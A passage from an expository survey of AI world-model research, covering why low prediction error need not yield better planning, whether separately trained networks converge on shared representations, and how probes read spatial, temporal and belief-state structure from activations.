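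The difference would matter if something disturbed the planet, such as a passing star that nudged it onto a new ellipse. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would then be fitting points from both orbits, and its predictions should suffer until all 100 come from the new one. A network that calculates the force from two positions should recover as soon as both come from the new orbit.

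Even the force model covers only part of Newton's law. Unlike the ellipse model, it has the right force, but only for a sun of one mass. The central mass was the same in every training orbit, so the network could predict the orbits without representing it. Mitchell's test is to predict how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier, and this network would presumably still compute the force for the original mass.

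Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model with the right mechanism will generalise to radically new situations. But in their tests, the network with the longer context predicted orbits more accurately. They attribute this to that network's ellipse model being less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between the two networks by prediction error alone would pick the one whose activations encode force less well.

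## Whether lower prediction error makes a better model for planning

Engineers often build a world model so that an agent can plan with it. The agent uses the model to predict where each of several actions would lead, scores each predicted result, for example by its distance from a goal, and takes the action with the lowest score. In *closed-loop* planning, the agent repeats this process after observing what actually happened.

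Researchers often rank world models by prediction error. *SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared four designs by their error over 90 predicted steps, leaving out rewards and planning to test whether the models had learned the rules of their environments. The model with the lowest error might not lead to the best choices, as a small example shows.

| Action | True cost | Cost predicted by model A | Cost predicted by model B |
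|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Both models are off by 2 for every action, so both have a mean squared error of 4. An agent using model A picks action 1, the best one, while an agent using model B picks action 3, the worst. Lower error doesn't guarantee a better choice. A model that predicted costs of 2.1, 1.9 and 3 would have a mean squared error of only 0.41, but an agent using it would pick action 2.

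Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They found that a model's accuracy in predicting the next step did not always correlate with how well an agent performed when using the model. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, describe two ways this can happen. An agent may seek out the few states where a mostly accurate model is wrong, because it chooses actions that the model's errors make look better than they are. Or an agent with an inaccurate model may act in ways that never expose the model's errors. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that recent research on generative world models has run into the same problem but has not adopted the existing tools for dealing with it.

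### Shared and action-relative error

Model A's errors don't affect which action it chooses, because they are the same for every action. A model's mean squared error is the sum of two parts. The shared part is the square of its average error across the actions, and the *action-relative* part is the variance of its errors. Model A's mean squared error of 4 is all shared. Model B's average error is 2/3, so its shared part is 0.44 and its action-relative part is 3.56.

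*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this split to study models that predict a compressed internal description of future images. The researchers tested four types of model on four simulated tasks: pushing an object, moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm and moving a block. They compared the predicted and actual results of 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting states per task.

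Shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 model–task pairs. The researchers then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 pairs, correcting only the action-relative part left more total error than correcting only the shared part, but it ranked the action sequences better and picked a better top 30. Correcting only the shared part did not clearly work better in any of the 16 pairs.

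Shared errors can still make an agent choose the wrong action. Unlike Models A and B, which predict costs, these models predict outcomes, and the planner then calculates each outcome's squared distance from the goal. Suppose the goal is at position 0 and two actions lead to positions 1 and −2. A shared error of +2 changes the predicted positions to 3 and 0, so the agent picks the second action even though the first ends closer to the goal. In a separate experiment with another model, LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part of the error led to better actions on two tasks.

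The size of each part also depends on which actions are compared. The 300 sequences came from the final round of a search, so they were probably quite similar. With four sequences per start that were more varied, action-relative error was the larger part in 15 of 16 pairs.

Min and colleagues tested whether training models to get the differences between actions right improves planning. They tried six training objectives on four tasks with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 runs. None of the new objectives they tested in closed-loop planning produced a confirmed gain over ordinary training. On the arm task, one objective reduced action-relative error by 8.4% compared with ordinary training of the same length, but the agent's success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from −8.1 to +3.5.

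Squared error can also fall for reasons that don't help a planner. If a model can't predict which way an action will move things, predicting very little movement can reduce its error. On the pushing task, ordinary training shrank the predicted differences between actions 20 steps ahead from 71% to 25% of their true size, without clearly improving their direction. In a more extreme case, the researchers removed the part of LeWorldModel's training that keeps its internal descriptions of different images distinct. Prediction error fell about ten-thousandfold, because nearly identical descriptions are easy to predict, but success fell on every task.

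### Errors that affect decisions

A model can also make errors about parts of the world that don't matter for the task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this in a small grid where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve variables that describe the state, six matter for the task, such as the agent's position and whether it is carrying the key. The other six are irrelevant to it, such as the position of a randomly moving object.

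The researchers define *decision-relevant prediction error* as the squared error averaged over ten predicted steps, with each variable weighted by how much changing it would change the best result the agent could achieve. They made 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the true rules and trained seven neural networks, then used the same planning method with all 55 models.

Total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with planning success, compared with −0.84 for decision-relevant error. (A correlation of −1 would mean that planning success always fell as error rose.) Two of the noisy models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the agent reached the goal 97% of the time with the first, whose noise affected only irrelevant variables, and 37% of the time with the second.

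Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second task, a colour that had been irrelevant indicated which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. Planning with a model that had noise on that colour succeeded 97% of the time on the original task but only 82% on the new one. Planning with another model, which had slightly higher total error but noise on a different variable, succeeded 97% of the time on both.

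Wang and colleagues proved that errors on irrelevant variables cannot affect the agent's choices if the planner ignores those variables. Their planner was designed to ignore them, which makes the strong correlation less surprising. They also state that their measure ranks models correctly only when the models' errors have the same structure, such as random noise of the same kind.

The seven trained networks did not meet this condition, and neither measure ranked them reliably. Planning with the network that had the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time, because the network's predictions drifted into states unlike its training data. Another network was trained only on random actions, which rarely included picking up the key, and it never learned the effect of doing so. In its predictions, the door therefore stayed shut and the agent never reached the goal. Its total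 error was still no higher than that of noisy models with which planning succeeded 97% of the time, because picking up the key is a single rare event in an average over many ordinary ones.

### Value equivalence

Engineers can leave out of a model any parts of the world that don't affect decisions. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise. Many agents plan by giving each state a value, the total reward they expect from then on. To evaluate an action, such an agent adds the immediate reward to the average value of the possible next states, usually discounting future rewards a little. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same result with both models for every policy and value function in the set.

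For example, a robot's action might take it to the kitchen with probability 50%, the hall with 30% and the cellar with 20%. The kitchen and hall are each worth 10 and the cellar is worth nothing. Without immediate rewards or discounting, the action is worth 8. A model that gives the kitchen 80%, the hall 0% and the cellar 20% also gives the action a value of 8, even though its log loss is infinite whenever the robot ends up in the hall. If the hall were worth only 5, the correct value would be 6.5, but the model would still give 8.

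Each new value function can therefore rule out more models. In an environment with 20 states and five actions, one value function gives at most 100 equations, one for each combination of state and action. There are 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so determining them all generally takes 19 sufficiently different value functions. Grimm and colleagues proved that only the true model is right for all policies and all value functions.

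They also proved that when a model is too simple to represent the whole environment, the version with the lowest prediction error may not be value equivalent, even if another version of the same size is. In their experiments with small models, training for value equivalence led to better policies than training for prediction, especially for the most limited models.

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) required only that a model give every policy its true long-run value. Many models can meet this requirement, and the best policy according to any of them is also the best in the real environment. Such a model can be completely wrong about changes in irrelevant features, such as the background of an image, so an agent can succeed perfectly at one task with a wrong transition function. This is consistent with the theorems that competence over many goals requires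 a transition model, because a feature that is irrelevant to one goal may matter for another.

### Success with an inaccurate model

DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, learns a model to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but not what it will observe next. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted rewards well over a few steps of the agents' usual behaviour, but did worse over longer periods and for actions the agents rarely took.

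MuZero normally uses a learned policy to guide its search towards promising actions. When researchers removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely on two of the three tasks. On the third, it did much worse than the same search with the true rules. The learned policy had been keeping the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

An agent's success therefore shows at most that its model is good enough for the actions it considers, and other parts of the system may account for some of that success. Changing the task, or making the agent plan without its usual guidance, tests the model better than counting more successes of the same kind.

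### Training language models to predict their environment

Developers also train language-model agents to predict what they will observe after each action, hoping that this will help the agents act better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, tested whether the improvement comes from correct predictions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They rewarded one version for predictions that resembled the true next observation, another for predictions that resembled a real observation from the wrong occasion, and a third at random.

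| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success on a single try | Tasks solved at least once in 64 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 11.5% | 56% |
| True observations | 57% | 37.3% | 84% |
| Mismatched observations | 27% | 34.6% | 83% |
| Random rewards | 53% | 30.4% | 87% |

Training on true observations raised single-try success by 26 percentage points, but training on mismatched observations raised it by 23 while making predictions much worse. Someone who compared the agent only before and after training on true observations would have greatly overestimated how much the improvement in prediction helped.

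The untrained agent spent 25% of its steps repeating itself in loops, while the three trained versions spent 2% to 3% and compared alternative actions more often. These differences may account for much of the gain. When the prompt didn't list the allowed actions, the version trained on true observations succeeded 9% of the time, and the other two trained versions about 14%. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it had the highest single-try success rate of the three, but that was only 1.7%, compared with 1.1% and 1.3%.

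### Where better prediction helped

A planner needs some information about what actions do. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) describes an experiment that scaled how strongly a model's predictions responded to actions. Removing the response entirely increased prediction error and reduced planning success in all nine settings. In one setting, however, halving it increased both error and success.

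Further training often helps a little too. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026), it raised closed-loop success in 9 of 13 configurations, and the clearest gain was 3 points on one task. Planning with a consensus of several models brought further gains, because a search can exploit one model's mistakes less easily when the other models don't share them. But in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which compares three versions of a world model, the version with the lowest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. The versions also differed in how much of the past they were given as input, which might explain the result instead.

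Comparing an agent that predicts with a matched agent that doesn't can show whether prediction helps it act. According to *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), no current robot benchmark makes this comparison separately for each ability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in WebShop, a simulated online shop where a purchase ends the task. They let seven language-model agents use a separate world model to check the likely result before buying. With up to two checks, the success rate rose for all seven agents, from 17.7% to 33.3% for GPT-4 Turbo but only from 61% to 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Allowing more checks did not consistently help. The experiment shows that a fairly accurate model is better than none, but not how much a more accurate one would help.

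*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) gives more direct evidence about accuracy. Researchers trained networks to solve Rubik's cubes, some with explicit training to predict the cube's state. That training made the state easier for probes to read, and those networks solved more cubes after reinforcement learning. The more accurately a probe could read the state, the more a network tended to gain from reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that nearly every part of a cube's state matters for solving it, so a planner could safely ignore few of a model's errors.

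## Comparing models that were trained separately

Researchers can compare a model's internal states with the true state of a Rubik's cube, but for most AI systems nobody has a true state to use. They can still compare the internal states of different models. If different teams train networks on different data and the networks end up organised in the same way, one explanation is that they all learned that organisation from the same world.

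Agreement between separately trained models is strong evidence that they are accurate only if they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose two witnesses each try to pick a getaway car out of 100 cars. Each is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. Both pick the right car 25% of the time and the same wrong car only about 0.25% of the time, so if they agree, there is a 99% chance that they are right. But if one innocent car looks so suspicious that two mistaken witnesses name the same car 90% of the time, the chance that they are right when they agree falls to 53%.

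### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their designs, training tasks and types of data differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that better models recover more of the world that casts them. The paper relates this hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. Laudan compiled his list of successful false theories to refute that view.

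"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compares a vision model with a language model using 1,024 captioned photographs from Wikipedia. The vision model turns each photograph into a vector, and the language model does the same with each caption. For a photograph of a lighthouse, one finds the ten other photographs with the closest vectors, then the ten other captions with vectors closest to that of the lighthouse's caption. If three of those captions belong to any of those ten photographs, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* is the average over all the photographs. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on this set.

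Among 78 vision models, those that could handle more visual tasks were more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better agreed more closely with vision models. But the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, which means that when each model listed the ten items it represented as most similar to a given item, the two lists shared fewer than two on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

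"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that separately trained models should come to organise information in similar ways because fewer internal organisations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. Nayebi's proof that competent agents with minimal memories must group their experiences in the same way also suggests convergence.

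Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. Some networks learn by predicting which things occur close together in time. In the ideal case, the similarity between the vectors for a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose rain and umbrellas each occur in 10% of moments, and occur together in 5%. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in 1%. The actual rate is five times that, so their similarity is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, then the pictures occur together as often as the events do, and so do the descriptions. A network trained on either will therefore learn the same similarity, 2.3.

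This argument depends mostly on the one-to-one assumption. Huh and colleagues concede that words may not convey what a total solar eclipse is like, and that no image easily conveys a belief in free speech. The assumption also rules out hidden causes, because an event's picture must capture everything about it. Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be just an index for observations, without any physical meaning. In that case, the networks share only a record of which observations go together.

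*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the platonic interpretation. It argues that the supposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge to it.

### How much agreement survives stricter tests

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines several measures, including *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). CKA compares two models' full tables of similarities between items and runs from 0 to 1. Even for unrelated models, it rises with the number of dimensions in their vectors relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and larger models have more layers. Comparing a 32-layer network with a 24-layer one gives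 768 pairs, any of which could score highly by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, for many shuffles and set the zero point at a score that only about 5% of them exceeded. The correction reduced the correlation between vision-language CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between the nearest-neighbour score and ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between items.

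In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that vision and language models agree much even about which items are neighbours. Among only 1,024 photographs, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car, so any two reasonable models will pick it. Among millions, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the measure had not stopped working.

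The agreement score between vision and language models held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours instead of the nearest ten. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. Longer captions raised the score only up to about 100 to 250 words. Among recent language models, better results on tests of reasoning and knowledge no longer come with closer agreement with vision models.

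The best recent evidence for the hypothesis comes from comparing directions instead of neighbours. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 25 vision models and 19 language models. They put each model's vectors on a common scale, rotated one model's vectors to line up with another's, and tested the match on items they had not used to choose the rotation. They then measured whether the step from one item to another, such as from "cat" to "dog", points the same way in both models. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

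For steps between concepts, the average score was 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models, and 0.49 between a language model and a vision model. Untrained networks scored near zero. A score of 0.49 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, while unrelated directions are typically about 90 degrees apart.

These results are compatible with those of Koepke and colleagues, because Shang and colleagues represent each concept by the average of its members. Averaging removes the detail within categories that vision and language models arrange differently. Shang and colleagues' scores were 0.18 to 0.28 lower for individual photographs and captions.

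Separately trained text models represent texts similarly enough that one model's vectors can be translated into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a method that learns to do this without seeing the same text encoded by both models. In two of its tests, the closest match to a translated vector was the right text 99% and 95% of the time.

### Shared data and shared designs

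Agreement this close needs a common cause, but the cause could be the training data rather than the world. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that two models were more similar when their datasets or their tasks overlapped more, and that combining both kinds of overlap had the strongest effect.

Models can share a source of bias even if they have no training data in common, because people choose both what to photograph and what to write about. If photographers mostly show cows on grass, and writers mostly mention them there, then a vision model and a language model will both represent cows as close to grass, regardless of how many cows live in barns. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that by studying networks we may ultimately be studying "the structure of data and its generating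 processes". Those processes include the habits of photographers and writers.

A shared design can also make networks alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, but versions with random weights scored 0.864, so training had made the models less alike. The inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe may account for part of that high score, since these models' vectors have more entries than there were problems. But the untrained models also scored higher on a nearest-neighbour measure, with 0.592 compared to 0.435 for the trained ones.

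The networks' design explains the results of Shang and colleagues less well, because their untrained networks had almost no directions in common. Shared data remains a serious rival explanation. To separate its influence from that of the world, researchers would need models trained on data from sources with different biases, which is hard to arrange when most of the data comes from the internet.

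### The same picture from two different networks

Two systems that behave identically may be organised differently inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture shows the network's entire behaviour because it includes the output for every input.

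One network produces a picture of a nearly symmetrical skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones would have "offspring". Kumar and colleagues gave a second network the same architecture with new random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to copy the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

Because the inputs are pixels, researchers can also draw each internal unit's activation as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and later layers build on it. The network computes most features once and uses them for both sides of the face. In the copy, the internal pictures are patchy and disorderly, and the two sides become symmetrical only in the final layer.

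Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the copy, changing a single weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. The contrast remained when the researchers changed the weights in random directions. That test doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, which can make the same information look messy or neat, so the copy's disorder probably wasn't only a result of how the activations were displayed.

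The experiment doesn't show how common such disorder is in large models, because producing one picture is a tiny task and people had selected the Picbreeder skull over many generations. Kumar and colleagues point to a possible sign of it in GPT-3, an early large language model, which correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They acknowledge that such signs are harder to find in newer models. Still, the skulls show that two networks can produce the same output for every possible input without representing a regularity such as symmetry in the same way.

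A similarity score can register internal differences that hardly affect what one can read from a network. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) started pairs of networks from the same weights. One network in each pair learned the handwritten digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then had identical training on all ten digits. In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks' accuracy came within 0.2 percentage points, but their average CKA, a measure of how similar their internal representations are, was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a longer run with five pairs, the internal difference remained after 50,000 rounds of identical training. Yet linear probes trained with 500 examples per digit were almost equally accurate for both training orders.

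### Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

Researchers often allow some adjustment before they compare two systems, because few would match exactly without it. But with enough adjustment, the wrong model may fit as well as the right one. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this happens when researchers use vision models to explain human judgements.

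In one study, people saw three photographs at a time and picked the odd one out, giving 4.5 million answers in total. For each of 20 vision models, researchers fitted a linear transformation of the model's vectors to those answers. Several models then predicted people's choices nearly as well as the inconsistency between people allows, and none was significantly better than all the others.

Avitan and Golan tested whether the best fit identifies the right model by replacing the people with one of the fitted models, which generated artificial answers as inconsistent as human ones. They then refitted all 20 models from scratch, including the one that had generated the answers, and compared how well each predicted them.

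| Candidate models | Artificial answers used for fitting | How often the true source won |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | a few thousand | under 20% |
| 20 | 100,000 | under 50% |
| 20 | 4.2 million | under 80% |
| 30 | 4.2 million | about 70% |

Picking one of the 20 models at random would succeed 5% of the time, so the fit gives some evidence of which model produced the answers. But the errors were systematic, with one model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, repeatedly fitting best when another had produced the answers. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights did not help. Less flexible transformations made the source easier to identify but predicted people's real choices less well.

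Real comparisons are harder still, because the candidates don't include the true source, here the human visual system. A match means less when more recodings are allowed, as with Newman's cups. Shang and colleagues allow only a rotation once the vectors are on a common scale, so the agreement they find is more informative than a fit with a freely chosen linear transformation.

### Shared mistakes

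If researchers ruled out shared data, shared designs and lenient measures as explanations, agreement between models would show that they have some structure in common. That structure would consist of relations among inputs, such as which ones are alike, so it would support at most the kind of claim structural realists make. The models could still have the wrong transition function or causal mechanism, and the shared relations could themselves be wrong.

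Similarity scores also can't show what a shared internal state represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this as the *disjunction problem*. In a standard philosophical example, a state responds to horses and to cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "horse or badly lit cow" and always be right. Two networks that shared this state would match perfectly under either interpretation.

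Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so growing agreement among better models does not by itself show that they are converging on the truth. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

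Internal similarity isn't a reliable sign of correctness either. In a separate comparison, Usama and Chang found that pairs of models had an average CKA of 0.959 on problems that both got wrong and 0.897 on problems that both got right. They suggest that hard problems make each model spread its attention across the whole text, which makes the models' internal states more alike. In mathematics, however, models were more similar on the problems that more of them solved, perhaps because there are fewer ways to do a sum correctly.

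## Reading states and relations from a network's activations

Similarity scores don't show what any part of a network's activations stands for, but researchers can use a probe to check whether one chosen quantity, such as a city's latitude, can be predicted from the activations. They run the network on the names of cities whose latitudes they know and record the activations at some layer. They then fit a simple function, the probe, to predict latitude from the activations for some of the cities, and measure its accuracy on the rest.

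### Controls for a probe

An accurate probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. To measure this risk, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo, an early language network. They also trained probes on a control task, in which every distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict random tags, so a probe can succeed on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

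| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The larger probe was very slightly better at identifying parts of speech, but it could memorise nearly everything, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

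Selectivity depends on how easily words can be told apart in the activations, as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probes read an untrained network. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that a lookup table would solve the control task for every word in the training set, which makes the task a rather unnatural comparison.

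Untrained networks are a useful control because random weights scramble the input but often preserve much of its information, so a probe may succeed even if the network has learned nothing. A third control applies the same kind of probe to the raw input. Li and colleagues use it to decide whether a network learned its world model. The probe that read force from an orbit network passed this test. None of these controls shows whether the network uses what the probe reads.

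### Maps of place and time

The best-known probes of how a language model represents the world come from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, among other things, and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. On names not used to train them, linear probes of the largest model predicted the latitude and longitude of places with an R² of 0.91 and the death years of historical figures with an R² of 0.84. Probes with a hidden layer were barely more accurate. For places within New York City, the R² was only 0.36.

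Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a model without a map could produce such results. Suppose its activations only record which country a place is in. The probe can then learn a latitude for each country, say 46 degrees north for France, and predict it for every French town, so the geography would be in the probe. To test for this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They then measured the share of other places whose predictions were closer to a target's true location than the target's own prediction was. Leaving out the target's country raised this share from 7% to 16%, where random guessing gives 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position. They considered this weak evidence for a real map, since the model might also record which larger region a place is in.

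The map could also come from word co-occurrence. Places in one region share languages, foods and neighbours, so writers use similar words around their names. Li and colleagues therefore think more work is needed to show that Llama-2 learned a world model in their sense.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did some of that work. He repeated the probes with *static word vectors*, which summarise the company each word keeps and stay the same in every sentence. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. A smaller Llama-2 model reached about 0.88 and 0.78. But many names are ambiguous, and a vector for "Paris" mixes the city in France with the one in Texas. When Barenholtz used static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which keep such places apart, most of the gap closed:

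| On items with a Wikipedia vector | Static article vectors | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R² for latitude | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| R² for year of death | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Median error for places | 2,448 km | 758 km |
| Correlation for latitude within countries | 0.25 | 0.36 |

A high R² is weak evidence here. Barenholtz found that predicting each place's position as the average for its true country gives an R² of 0.96, higher than any of the models, even though this uses no information about where in the country the place is. When he left out whole continents, every representation did worse than guessing the average position.

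The comparison is limited because the article vectors come with the right place already identified, whereas Llama-2 has to work it out from the name. Averaging Llama-2's input vectors over each name gave an R² of only 0.53 for latitude, so the model did more than pass on its input. It also had to learn these associations from text, since it wasn't given a table of co-occurrence counts. Still, Barenholtz's result shows that fixed associations can explain most of a probe's success, and that Llama-2's advantage is mostly in placing things in the right country or century.

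Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why word co-occurrence can contain a map. They found that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and proved that word vectors fitted to such statistics must arrange the months in a loop.

The four seasons illustrate why. Suppose each season's association with itself is 1, with the next or previous season 0, and with the opposite season −1. Word vectors are fitted so that their dot products approximate these associations. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) reproduce the associations exactly and place spring, summer, autumn and winter in order around a square. With twelve months, the shape is closer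 to a circle. The same argument gives curves for historical years and stretched maps for places.

Karkada and colleagues then deleted all the co-occurrences between months, and the vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Words like "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, so each month's association with them is enough to place it. This makes the map harder to dismiss as "mere statistics", because the shape of the statistics comes partly from a latent variable in the world, the time of year. But such maps also depend on what people write. Two distant cities that often appear in the same news stories would presumably end up too close together.

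### A shape predicted in advance

Researchers can run a stricter test when they know the process that generates the data. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues used computational mechanics, the theory behind causal states, to predict the arrangement of a network's activations before examining them.

They explain the idea with a machine that prints 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, *zero*, *one* and *random*, named after what it prints next. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first digit they see is 0, the machine was either in *zero*, which always prints 0, or in *random*, which prints 0 half the time. *Zero* is twice as likely, so the machine is now in *one* with probability 2/3 and in *zero* with probability 1/3. Repeating this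 calculation after each digit gives the observer's *belief state*, the probabilities of all the hidden states given the digits seen so far.

| Digits seen | Belief (*zero*, *one*, *random*) | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the digit after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 50% | 100% |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after. We can draw each belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The first belief is in the centre, the second is halfway along a side and the third is at a corner. The *belief-state geometry* is the arrangement of all the points an observer could reach.

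Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. Plotted in a triangle, the correct beliefs about the hidden state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final activations to these beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal appeared gradually during training and remained when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

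This is better evidence than reading off a single label, because the prediction could have failed in many more ways. A linear probe can often fit a yes-or-no label by chance, as in the example with eight pictures. Here it had to place thousands of points (three letters make 6,561 sequences of length eight alone) with only 65 adjustable numbers for each hidden state. The researchers also could not choose a convenient pattern afterwards, because the theory had already fixed it. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) used predicted shapes to compare rival descriptions of the same data. The activations of trained networks fitted the beliefs from a description that uses the mathematics of quantum theory substantially better than they fitted the beliefs from a classical approximation. Untrained networks did not produce the geometry.

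Fitting a map to the predicted shape might still force a match. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) avoids this problem by finding the directions in which activations vary most, which doesn't require using the beliefs. In transformers trained on Mess3, the final layer again matched the predicted fractal. The middle of the network contained a markedly different fractal, so the match doesn't arise automatically in every layer.

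Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though, because its beliefs are a linear function of the probabilities for the next letter, so any network that predicts well has them in its output. This world model would not count as emergent under Li and colleagues' conditions. A second process prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It is more informative because many of its 36 beliefs give the same prediction for the next bit. Shai and colleagues could not read these beliefs well from any single layer, but they could from all the layers together. Distances between the decoded beliefs closely followed the theoretical distances (R² of 0.95) and followed differences in next-bit predictions much less closely (R² of 0.31).

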